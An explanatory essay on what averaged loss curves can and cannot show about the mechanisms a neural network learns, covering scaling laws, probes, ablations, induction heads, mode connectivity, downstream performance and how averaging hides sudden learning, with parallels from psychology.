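# What aggregate loss curves can and cannot reveal about the mechanisms inside a neural network

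## Loss curves, mechanisms and the claims that connect them

A loss curve plots a neural network's prediction error, called the loss, against training time, network size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Training is meant to reduce the loss, so engineers watch the curve to see whether a training run is healthy. Researchers also read loss curves for hints about what a network has learned. A sudden drop can suggest that a new internal mechanism has formed, and a long flat stretch can suggest that nothing has changed inside the network. Whether such readings are sound depends on how the loss, a single averaged number, relates to the many computations inside the network.

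### One number from millions of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example of "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model gives "sugar" a high probability. The loss on a single token, called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605 (Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*).

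An aggregate loss curve plots the mean of many per-token losses. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of language models, so that others could study how training proceeds. Each Pythia training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a single point on the training curve is the mean of 2,097,152 separate losses. That mean gives equal weight to a closing bracket and the surname of an obscure chemist. As a result, Trott points out, a researcher has to break the average down to tell whether a model learns parts of speech, simple grammar and word meanings all at once or one after another.

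Training loss is measured on the examples the network is currently learning from, and test loss on examples held back from training. The two tend to be close for large language models, because these models train on most passages only once. The standard Pythia models, for example, train on about 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 334 billion. The two losses can differ widely in small experiments that repeat the same few examples thousands of times. Grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect, was observed in such experiments.

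Accuracy measures how often the model's top answer is correct, regardless of how confident the model was. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.45 while a wrong answer stays at 0.50, the loss on that question falls from 2.30 to 0.80 nats, but the accuracy stays at zero. A small further rise makes the right answer the most probable, and the accuracy on that question goes to one. The same gradual learning can therefore look smooth in the loss and abrupt in the accuracy.

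### Curves of one run and curves of many

Two quite different graphs go by the name of loss curve. One follows a single network through a single training run, and each point is a moment in that run. On the other, each point is the final loss of a separate network, and the horizontal axis is model size, data or computation. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, keep the two apart as the loss trajectory and the end-point scaling law. A common form of the end-point law is

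L = L\* + αC^β

where C is the computation spent on training, L\* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and α and β are constants that researchers fit to small runs (β is negative, so the loss falls as C grows).

This difference matters for inferences about mechanisms because only the first kind of curve follows one set of weights as it changes. A bend in the second kind would reflect a difference between networks that trained separately and may work differently inside.

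The two curves are related in a regular way. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that when training length suits model size, the whole training curves of different models fall onto a single shape after a simple rescaling. Bu and colleagues combined that shape with the end-point law to forecast the entire curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%, using runs of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters.

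They did this without knowing anything about the models' circuits. Their results also show how much a curve's shape depends on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of weight updates changes during training. A curve that steepens towards the end of a run may reflect only the planned reduction in the learning rate.

### Terms for what happens inside

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as whether a word is a noun. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, also requires that changing the activation change the behaviour that goes with the property. Its example is a direction in a chat model's activations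 that researchers can strengthen or suppress to make the model refuse requests or comply with them.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The components are often attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. In the best-known circuit, one head records at each token which token came before it, and a second, the induction head, uses that information to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. "Mechanism" is a broader term for the features and circuits that produce a given behaviour.

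To see when a mechanism appeared, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Comparing checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 2,000 shows what changed in between. Researchers also need more than one run, because the results can depend on the seed, the random number that sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained more copies of five small Pythia models so that each size had ten runs with different seeds. A circuit that appears in only one of ten runs reveals little about how such models learn in general.

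A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether a feature can be read from them. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used probes to recover parts of speech, among other things, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. A probe can score well by memorising which word goes with which label, so they trained a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracted its score. Even with this correction, a probe can't show that the model uses the information, which can be present in the activations without being used. To test for use, researchers can ablate a component, such as one attention head, by removing or overwriting it and seeing which abilities get worse.

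### Six claims, from weak to strong

Wang and colleagues take it as a starting point that nobody can tell from the averaged training loss when a given behaviour, circuit or feature arises, or how it does so. For a curve read on its own, and for features and circuits, that is a fair warning. But people draw several different conclusions from curves, and some of them ask for much less:

1. Something changed in the network.
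2. It changed at this time.
3. The network acquired a particular behaviour.
4. A new circuit formed.
5. This particular circuit formed.
6. This circuit caused the change in loss.

A test-loss curve can establish the first claim by itself. If the test examples and evaluation procedure are fixed, the same weights give the same loss. So if the loss differs between two checkpoints, the weights differ, and so do the model's predictions on at least some of the examples. Training loss gives slightly weaker evidence, because each step uses a fresh batch, and a harder batch can raise the loss even if the weights haven't changed.

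Determining when the change happened requires frequent measurements and some smoothing of the noise. Loss curves are good for this because most runs log the loss at every step or almost every step. However, the curve shows when the average loss changed, and a change in the learning rate can cause that.

Many different improvements could lower the mean loss by the same amount, so showing that the network acquired a particular behaviour requires testing for it. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) did this in the Pythia models for ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". At each checkpoint, they measured the distance between the model's representations of a word in pairs of sentences, then scored how well those distances predicted people's ratings of how closely the two uses were related. Scores shifted markedly around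 steps 1,000 and 2,000. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, was close to its final score by step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training. At the end of training, its distances accounted for only 15% of the variation in the human ratings, compared with 52% for a model with 410 million parameters. These scores are a proxy for behaviour, because they are based on the models' representations rather than the text the models would produce.

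A better score does not show that a new circuit formed, because existing parts might have grown stronger or the model might have learned a few useful word associations. To tell which happened, a researcher has to look inside the model. Rivière and Trott measured each head's attention from "lamb" back to the telling word, "marinated", throughout training. In the third layer of the smallest model, two of the four heads began to attend to that word at about the time the score rose.

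To identify which circuit formed, researchers must say what it computes and show that the behaviour depends on it. When Rivière and Trott ablated the two heads, performance fell by more than when they ablated heads at random. Ablation did no harm at the earliest checkpoints, as expected, since the model could not yet tell the senses apart. But ablation did not eliminate performance, and in the larger model other heads seemed able to compensate for the missing ones. It is even less certain what the heads compute. In the test sentences, the disambiguating word always came immediately before the ambiguous one. The small model's heads proved fragile when the experimenters put "kind of" between the two words or changed the disambiguating word's part of speech, so they may do little more than attend to the previous word. Rivière and Trott repeated the analysis of training for all the seeds of the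 small model, so the timing is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

They did not set out to test the sixth claim. They measured agreement with human ratings, not the loss, so their experiment does not show that the heads account for any fall in the loss curve or for the size of one. Barez and colleagues note that ablating a component in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that the component's formation made the behaviour develop. To show that, researchers have to intervene in training by preventing the circuit from forming, or helping it form sooner, and see whether the drop in loss disappears or moves. One general design is the forked run, in which two or more continuations start from the same checkpoint and differ in a single factor.

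The list is ordered by the evidence each claim requires, which may not be the order in which events happen. A circuit may grow for some time before it shows in the model's behaviour.

### Why researchers want to infer from the loss

Recording the loss takes almost no extra computation, because training computes it anyway. Measuring a model's internals after training requires saved checkpoints. Pythia runs last 143,000 steps, and the developers saved 154 checkpoints for each model: one at the start, ten at widening intervals up to step 512, and one every thousand steps after that. They saved none between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where Rivière and Trott saw performance shift. An event inside the model during that interval can be dated only to within 2.1 billion tokens, while the loss has a value for every step.

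Probing also takes a lot of labour. Wang and colleagues tested 12 linguistic properties at every layer and checkpoint, using real and random labels and three seeds for each, which came to roughly 22,000 probes for their 16-layer model. Every probe tested for a property the researchers had thought of beforehand, whereas a loss curve can be recorded without such a hypothesis.

A loss curve can also reveal real problems. Of the fifty runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared, two had unusual accuracy for their size, and only those two had loss spikes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that laboratories predict a planned model's final loss with reasonable accuracy and use departures from the prediction to catch problems early in a run. The researchers would like to do the same for capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behaviour, where prediction is far less advanced.

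The demand for early warning has the same source. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the way models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Barez and colleagues argue that if a dangerous ability can appear with a little more training or a slightly larger model, tests on an intermediate checkpoint give limited assurance about the finished one.

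Their survey also describes how researchers look for transitions, meaning qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal structure, whether sudden or not. The crudest method is to look for a bump in the slope of the aggregate loss. Most transitions are too small to produce one, so a smooth slope is, according to the survey, no evidence that nothing happened. Testing one capability at every checkpoint detects changes that the average hides, provided someone has chosen the right capability. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, avoid having to choose one by breaking up the changes in loss and grouping the examples on which the loss changed in similar ways.

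The most direct method is a progress measure, a number computed from the network's internals that moves gradually as a mechanism takes shape. It can rise before behaviour changes, as an early warning must. But researchers usually build one by studying the completed mechanism at the end of training and then going back over the saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective in this way. A laboratory in the middle of a run has no completed mechanism to study, only the loss so far and the results of whatever tests it chose to include.

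## What the height of the loss establishes

A single point on a loss curve can prove that a network is doing more than using certain simpler strategies, if we know the lowest loss those strategies can reach on the same data. For example, if none of them can get below 0.69 nats and the network scores 0.60, the network must be doing something more.

### A floor for each strategy

In expectation over fresh data, cross-entropy is the sum of two quantities:

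L = H + D

H is the entropy of the next token given its context, the tokens that come before it. It measures how unpredictable the data would be even to a perfect predictor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, averaged over the contexts in the data. In each context, the divergence is Σ p ln(p/q), summed over every possible next token, where p is the token's true probability and q is the probability the model gives it. D can't be negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are right in every context that occurs. Training can't change H, so any fall in the expected loss is a fall in D.

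A strategy that ignores part of the context cannot achieve an expected loss lower than the entropy of the next token given the information it does use. This floor is usually higher than H. A model with an expected loss below the floor must be using some of the information that the strategy ignores. This holds for any architecture, because the argument depends only on the model's predictions.

### A chain of two letters

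Suppose the data are long sequences of the letters A and B, in which each letter repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Over a long sequence the two letters are equally common.

A predictor that ignores context can do no better than give each letter a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If a predictor can use every previous letter except the last, the most informative one is the second-to-last. The next letter matches it if the sequence repeats twice or switches twice, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The lowest loss it can reach is therefore −0.82 ln 0.82 − 0.18 ln 0.18, or 0.471 nats. A predictor that can use the last letter can reach −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats. Earlier letters can't lower the loss further, so H is 0.325 nats.

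A loss of 0.60 proves that the model uses context, but does not show which part. A model that uses only the last letter has a loss of 0.60 if it assigns a probability of 0.56 to that letter repeating. A model without access to the last letter has the same loss if it assigns a probability of 0.58 to the next letter matching the second-to-last one.

A model with a loss of 0.40 must be using the last letter, because no predictor that ignores that letter can get below 0.471. But the model may be using the letter badly, and the loss alone doesn't show how. A model that puts the chance of a repeat at 0.75 is too cautious and one that puts it at 0.978 is too confident, yet both have a loss of about 0.40.

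When the loss is exactly 0.325, D is zero, so the model gives a repeat a probability of 0.9 in every context that occurs. This determines its behaviour on these data but not its circuit. One network might store a small table that turns the current letter into a prediction, and the table could be in an attention head or in the layers after it. Another might count how often letters have repeated so far in the sequence and predict repeats at that rate. After 2,000 letters, the counting network's expected loss is about 0.00025 nats above the optimum, so the two networks have the same loss to three decimal places. On a sequence in which letters repeat half the time, the first network would still predict repeats with a probability of 0.9, while the second would adjust to 0.5.

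The floors apply to expected loss on fresh data. A network that has memorised its training set can recognise a sequence from its earlier letters, and so get below 0.471 on that set without using the last letter. A measured loss is only an estimate, but for the optimal predictor here, 10,000 test letters give a standard error of about 0.007 nats, which is small enough to distinguish 0.325 from 0.471.

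Nobody knows the entropy H of ordinary text, so researchers can't say how far a language model is from perfect. They can still rule out that the model relies only on a particular strategy if its loss is below the lowest loss that strategy can reach. For simple strategies, such as always predicting tokens at their overall frequencies, they can estimate this floor by counting. Because the loss is a mean, a loss below the floor shows that the model does better than the strategy on some of the data, though not necessarily on all of it.

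### Steps in the curve that match known strategies

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied a harder version of this task in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They drew a new chain for every sequence, with two or three states and random transition probabilities, so the network had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself instead of memorising one chain.

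The researchers compared the network with two strategies. The unigram strategy counts how often each state has appeared so far and predicts the common ones. The bigram strategy uses only what followed earlier appearances of the current state. If state i has had N successors so far, and c of them were state j, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is (c + 1)/(N + k), where k is the number of states. With two states, if B has followed A seven times out of eight, the estimate is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 8/10.

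The loss of a two-layer transformer fell quickly, hardly moved for a long stretch, and then fell quickly again. During the plateau, the loss was about that of the unigram strategy. The second drop brought it close to that of the bigram strategy, which is nearly optimal. Once the loss fell below that of the unigram strategy, the network had to be using more than the overall frequencies.

The plateau is weaker evidence, since many imperfect strategies could have the same average loss as the unigram strategy. Edelman and colleagues therefore compared the network's outputs with those of each strategy throughout training. On the plateau, the outputs were much closer to the unigram strategy's, and around the second drop they shifted towards the bigram strategy's. They also changed the data so that overall frequencies carried no information. Networks trained on those data learned faster and had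 no long plateau, which is stronger evidence linking the plateau to the unigram strategy than the match in height.

Edelman and colleagues identified the circuit by looking at the attention patterns. By the end of training, the two layers formed an induction head circuit, in which the second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. This matches a design the researchers had written by hand to prove that two layers were enough. One-layer networks never showed the second drop in loss.

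In a further experiment, each state depended on the previous two. The loss curve had more steps, which matched the unigram, bigram and three-token strategies. Networks with a single attention head never got below the bigram loss. The researchers could match losses to strategies this closely because the task, unlike ordinary text, has a short list of sensible strategies, and they could calculate the lowest loss each could reach.

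### Equal losses, token by token

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, found that models trained on the same data to the same average loss are mostly good at the same tokens. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters six times, each time with a different optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates. All six runs used the same initial weights and the same text in the same order.

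The researchers tested for a property they call relative generalization invariance. It holds between two models θ and θ′ if, for any two tokens d and d′,

L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′)

After 10,000 steps, the losses of two models, one trained with the optimizer Adam and the other with Muon, differed by a nearly constant amount across 20,480 batches of held-out text. The Muon model's losses were lower by a few hundredths of a nat on almost every batch.

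Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when the gap is constant. After 2,000 steps, it was above 0.95 between Adam and each of the other five optimizers, even for the worst of ten seeds. The result also held for single tokens and for runs with different starting weights. Models with 0.7 and 4.5 billion parameters behaved the same way, although the researchers compared only Adam and Muon at those sizes.

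"Nearly constant" still allows some disagreement between models. A second measure, the squared disagreement between two models divided by the squared variation between batches, fell below 0.05. Because this is a ratio of squares, the models could still disagree about a batch by roughly a fifth of the normal variation.

Agreement depended far more on the training data than on the optimizer. When one model trained on web pages and the other on scientific papers or computer code, the coefficient stayed below 0.95 throughout, even with the same optimizer. A very narrow model also did not match the standard one. The pattern of losses across tokens therefore reveals a good deal about a model's training data but rather little about how it was optimized.

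One explanation is that some tokens are harder than others for any model. Zhang and colleagues reject this because they could fit a network to any single token and bring the loss on that token down to about 0.001 nats, compared with an average of about 3.5 in normal training. That test seems too lenient, because a network can memorise a single token even if the token wasn't predictable from the rest of the training data. A surname, for example, may still be hard to predict for every model whose training data doesn't mention the person.

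The six models were much less alike internally. Zhang and colleagues matched them at the same validation loss and compared their weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for weights at right angles. Their similarity had started at 1. At a loss of 3.59 nats, similarity to the Adam model was 0.38 for the model trained with Muon and 0.26 for the one trained with Soap, another optimizer. The hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer, also became less similar during training.

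Two models with dissimilar weights may still use the same circuits. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not the model's predictions. Certain rotations of a transformer's hidden states also leave its output unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for several such symmetries and found that separately trained GPT-2 models were more alike than their raw weights suggest. Zhang and colleagues compared weights and hidden states directly, so these symmetries may explain some of the distance they measured.

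Their experiments with different architectures are better evidence that the computations differ. The losses followed nearly the same pattern when the researchers removed the signals that mark each token's position, or let attention reach only nearby tokens. A model without position signals has to get word order from some other part of its computation, so its circuitry must differ at least partly from that of a model with them.

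### Bumps that come from the batch

Zhang and colleagues also explain why training curves from different optimizers often have the same bumps in the same places. Each new point on a curve reflects both a new batch and one more weight update, and they measured the two effects separately. The difference in loss between consecutive batches, with the weights held fixed, was about 50 times larger than the effect of one update on a given batch.

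Most of the short-term movement in a raw training curve therefore comes from differences between batches of text. Because the relative difficulty of batches is nearly the same for all the models, runs that share a data order have bumps in the same places. Matching bumps in two such curves are not evidence that the same thing happened inside both networks.

Learning still shows over longer stretches of training because the effects of many updates add up if they mostly point the same way, while differences between batches tend to cancel out.

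### Networks that agree until the data change

Before large language models became the main subject of research, researchers had asked whether equally good networks work the same way. One approach is to measure the loss along the straight line between two networks' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, at the points (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ as t goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks have linear mode connectivity. A rise in the middle is called a barrier.

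Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, used this method on image classifiers that relied on different clues. They added a small box to photographs of animals and vehicles, and the position of the box indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box's position, while networks trained without boxes had to use the picture itself. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but the loss rose along straight paths between them, even after the researchers rearranged the neurons to match.

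The same experiments show how little a single score can reveal. The researchers took networks that had trained on a mixture of images with and without boxes, and trained them further on 2,500 clean images. A network given ordinary further training at a low learning rate scored 75.8% on images without boxes, and one trained with a method designed to stop it relying on the box scored 74.1%. The two look interchangeable on that test, but when the researchers put boxes in random positions, the first network's accuracy fell to 17.5%, while the second's was 73.4%. Like aggregate losses, these accuracies are averages over many examples.

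Lubana and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the features of the input that a network depends on. Two networks have the same mechanism if the same changes to the input raise their losses. This is a coarser test than comparing circuits, because two different circuits could both detect the box.

They also conjectured that two networks must have different mechanisms if no straight path of low loss connects them, even after accounting for symmetries. They proved this for a simple network with one hidden layer and supported it with experiments on larger ones. Those experiments accounted only for reordered neurons, because they argued that other symmetries were unlikely to matter much. But Theus and colleagues found that, in transformers, reordering alone often left barriers that a wider set of symmetries removed. A barrier between two transformers is therefore poor evidence of different mechanisms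 unless the researcher has accounted for the wider set.

Language models can also diverge from one another when the data contains no special clues. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, an earlier language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, and all their layers except the last started with the same weights. They fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between them.

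Models in the smaller cluster tended to classify one sentence as following from another if both contained the same words, whatever their order. They would be likely to label "The judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "The lawyer thanked the judge". Models in the larger cluster relied more on sentence structure, although they used other shortcuts. In a similar experiment on detecting duplicate questions, models well inside a cluster became more firmly settled in it as training continued.

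Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary test accuracy also differed somewhat between the clusters, so this is not a perfect case of networks with equal scores and different mechanisms. The large differences, however, appeared on sentences written to expose the shortcuts. Such differences can stay hidden in the loss because D, in the loss formula, counts only the contexts that occur in the data. If a kind of sentence supplies one token in a million, an error of 5 nats on each of those tokens adds 0.000005 nats to the average.

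### Equal loss and later performance

Companies care about loss largely because they expect it to predict downstream performance, or how well a model does on the tasks people will use it for. Loss does not always predict this, so the height of the curve alone does not establish what a model can do. Even if it did, it would not show which circuits the model uses.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested the expectation with artificial text. They generated sentences from their own random grammar, so they could calculate H exactly (3.196 nats). They then trained models to fill in missing words and used probes to read grammatical categories from the models' internal representations.

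| Model | Loss in nats | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil the representations | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two trained models each had 235 million parameters and were within 0.01 nats of the optimum. The lookup table is an imaginary model whose representations are the correct probabilities for the missing words. Its D is zero, but the probes did worst on its representations. Larger models also had more useful representations than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

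The test measured what a probe could extract from the representations. Someone using only the models' predictions for missing words would have found all three nearly indistinguishable. So equal loss is weaker evidence about a model that someone plans to train further than about one they will use as it is. The experiment was also deliberately extreme, and Liu and colleagues note that models trained on real text were still far from the optimum.

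Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about models used through prompts. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. On each task, scores plotted against training loss fell on the same curve for all three sizes, so model size made almost no difference at a given loss. A further 28 runs, with models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

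On four of the tasks, including school mathematics problems and the broad knowledge test MMLU, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then rose gradually. On the two multiple-choice tasks among them, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

These useful predictions about behaviour need only the height of the curve, once someone has trained comparable models and recorded which scores go with which losses. Du and colleagues kept the training text, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the architecture fixed. They point out that losses on different text are not directly comparable, so a loss of 2.2 nats has no special meaning for another laboratory's model. Models with the same score may also use different circuits. For example, small networks trained on modular addition can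 reach perfect accuracy with different algorithms.

Two later papers extend the finding. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that training setups with similar losses on the same data also had similar losses on many other tests. This held even for Llama and Mamba models, which have very different architectures, but changing the training data altered the relationship. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Average accuracy on five tasks, plotted against validation loss, again fell on one curve.

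The clearest counterexample comes from *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They noticed that a model can minimise its average loss over web text, mathematics and code with weights far from those that would be best for any one of them. They designed an optimizer that favours updates which help several kinds of text at once. At 3 billion parameters, it reached almost the same pre-training loss as the standard optimizer but improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15%.

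A simple model gives the reasoning. Suppose the loss on each kind of text is a bowl with the same curvature a, and the bottoms of the bowls are scattered with variance σ². If a network trains on K kinds of text, its expected loss on a new kind is

training loss + aσ²/K

so two networks with the same training loss will differ on new text if the bottoms are closer together for one than for the other.

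The difference in loss outside the training data was only 0.012 nats per token in the 3-billion-parameter model. But small differences can matter in long answers. If a model's loss fell by 0.012 nats on every token of a 200-token solution, the model would be about eleven times as likely to produce that solution.

Other exceptions involve different shapes of network or further training. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a model of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers after training both on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) took models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training, and trained them further on reasoning problems. In three of the five groups of models, a model with lower pre-training loss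 sometimes did worse after this further training than one with higher loss.

Some apparent exceptions may be noise. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), one of two 130-million-parameter models had a loss 0.017 nats lower than the other but no consistent advantage on seven tasks. However, models of that size score close to chance on several of those tasks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on single tasks varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next, especially in small models. Averages over several tasks vary less, as do measures based on the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

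The noise can't easily explain the gains in *Nexus*, because Chen and colleagues found them across several model sizes and data mixtures. Du and colleagues' results look more like a regularity among models trained in similar ways than a law that holds for any model with a given loss. A laboratory that changes its optimizer or the shape of its network has to check again which abilities go with which loss.

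## How averaging hides sudden changes

A network that learns everything in sudden jumps can have the same smooth loss curve as one that learns everything gradually, because jumps at many different times average out. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the aggregate loss, but they often can from the losses on individual examples.

### Any falling curve can be an average of steps

Suppose a model has to learn n skills, where a skill is whatever the model needs in order to predict some group of tokens. Each skill matters for an equal share of the data. The loss on a group is 1 while the model lacks the skill and 0 once it has it. If the model learns skill i all at once at time Tᵢ, the loss on that group is a step, which drops from 1 to 0 at Tᵢ. The aggregate loss is then the share of skills not yet learned:

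L(t) = (number of skills with Tᵢ > t) / n

Any curve that falls steadily from 1 towards 0 can be closely approximated by an average of n sudden steps, one for each skill. The first step occurs when the curve reaches 1 − 1/n, the second when it reaches 1 − 2/n, and so on. The average stays within 1/n of the curve, so with 1,000 skills the error is at most a thousandth of the curve's starting height. A power law, an exponential and a straight line can all be produced this way, so a smooth curve is no evidence against sudden learning.

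The argument also holds for real loss curves, which can be rescaled to run from one to zero, and for steps of unequal size. If few tokens depend on a skill, learning it all at once lowers the average loss too little to stand out from the variation between batches.

Averaging can't create a sudden drop from gradual ones. If the mean loss on a fixed set of examples falls by 0.5 nats within 100 training steps, the loss on at least one example must have fallen by 0.5 nats or more over the same steps. A sharp drop in test loss therefore shows that the loss on some examples fell just as sharply, but a smooth stretch doesn't show that the loss on each example changed smoothly.

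### One curve, two ways of learning

The ambiguity can be complete, as with the curve L(t) = 1/(1 + t/100), where t is the number of training steps. The curve falls to 0.5 at step 100 and 0.1 at step 900, and for large t it is close to the power law 100/t.

One network could produce this curve by learning each skill suddenly. It would have to learn a fraction p of its skills by step 100p/(1 − p). That is a tenth by step 11, half by step 100, nine-tenths by step 900 and 99% by step 9,900.

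A second network could produce the same curve by learning every skill gradually. Its loss on a skill with learning rate μ is e^(−μt), so each step removes the same proportion of the remaining loss. (This μ describes how fast one skill improves, and is not the learning rate that engineers set for a training run.) The rates differ between skills and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/100, which has density 100e^(−100μ). The aggregate loss is

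L(t) = ∫₀^∞ 100e^(−100μ) e^(−μt) dμ = 100/(100 + t) = 1/(1 + t/100)

With enough skills the two aggregate curves are the same at every step, so measuring them more precisely would not help. The losses on individual skills are quite different:

| | Step 100 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate loss of either network | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sudden learning: skills with a loss of exactly 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Sudden learning: skills with a loss of exactly 0 | 50% | 90% |
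| Sudden learning: skills with a loss between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Gradual learning: skills with a loss between 0.1 and 0.9 | 80% | 21% |

The losses at a single checkpoint are enough to tell the two networks apart. At step 100, the gradual network's losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the sudden network has no losses between those values.

The test is harder to interpret in a real network. An example may depend on ten skills that the model learns at different times, so its loss can fall gradually even if the model learns each skill suddenly. Researchers also need closely spaced checkpoints to follow examples through training. If they save one every 1,000 steps, an improvement that took 800 steps can look like a jump.

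### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem decades before language models existed. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces it to the 1930s, when researchers disagreed about whether animals learn by trial and error or by testing hypotheses. Krechevsky wrote at the time that valid information could come "only by studying the actual individual as an individual". Most later researchers moved to larger groups of small animals and averaged their learning curves. The averages made learning look slow and gradual, and hid how quickly many of the animals went from novice to expert.

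By the 1950s the question had become a mathematical one. If every individual follows a law of a certain form, does the group average follow a law of the same form? *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) traces the debate to papers by Sidman (1952), Hayes (1953), Bakan (1954) and Estes (1956). If learner i has a score of aᵢ + bᵢt, the average score is also a straight line, with the average intercept and the average slope. But the average of exponentials with different rates is not itself an exponential.

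Suppose two learners have errors of e^(−0.1t) and e^(−0.01t) after t trials. Their average error is 0.636 after 10 trials and 0.184 after 100. A single exponential that starts at 1 and passes through 0.636 at trial 10 would fall to 0.011 by trial 100. The average falls more slowly because the fast learner soon has almost nothing left to learn, so nearly all the later improvement comes from the slow one. The average therefore looks like a learner whose error falls by a smaller proportion with each trial, although that proportion is constant for both learners. If they had differed only in their starting errors, the average would also have been exponential.

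*One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn to sort objects by a rule, cites Estes's warning that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. Someone may discover the rule suddenly, but people discover it at different times, so the average on any block of trials mixes those who know the rule with those who don't.

Hayes's remedy was the backward learning curve, which aligns individuals at the trial on which each reached some standard of success, instead of at the first trial. If learning is sudden, the average of the realigned curves should show a jump. But realignment can exaggerate the jump, because if the standard is ten correct answers in a row, the answer just before the run must have been wrong, even for someone who was improving slowly.

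The best-known dispute over averaged curves concerned the power law of practice, which says that the time people take over a task falls as a power of the number of trials. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged results across participants in 15 experiments and found that a power function fitted better than an exponential in every one. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes how much psychologists built on this result. Under an exponential law, each trial removes a constant share of the improvement that remains, while under a power law that share shrinks, as if the capacity to learn were running out. In several theories of the mind, the power law was a fact to be explained, and Logan's instance theory derived it from a race between stored memories of earlier trials. Psychologists were inferring a mechanism from the shape of an averaged curve, much as researchers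 now do with neural networks.

In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves separately to each participant and condition in 17 data sets. An exponential fitted most of these individual curves better than a power function did. A year later, R. B. Anderson reported simulations in which averages of several other kinds of curve also resembled power functions, so a power law in the average doesn't imply that the individual curves are exponential.

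Evans and colleagues, including the three researchers who wrote the 2000 paper, reanalysed the same 17 data sets with a method that pools information across people without averaging their curves. They also allowed for a slow start before the main improvement and penalised functions for being more flexible. An exponential function performed best in 15 of the data sets, usually with a delayed start. A delayed power law performed best in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, and the standard power law performed best in none. The researchers treated different test items as separate conditions, because averaging over items with different learning rates can distort one person's curve in the same way as averaging over people.

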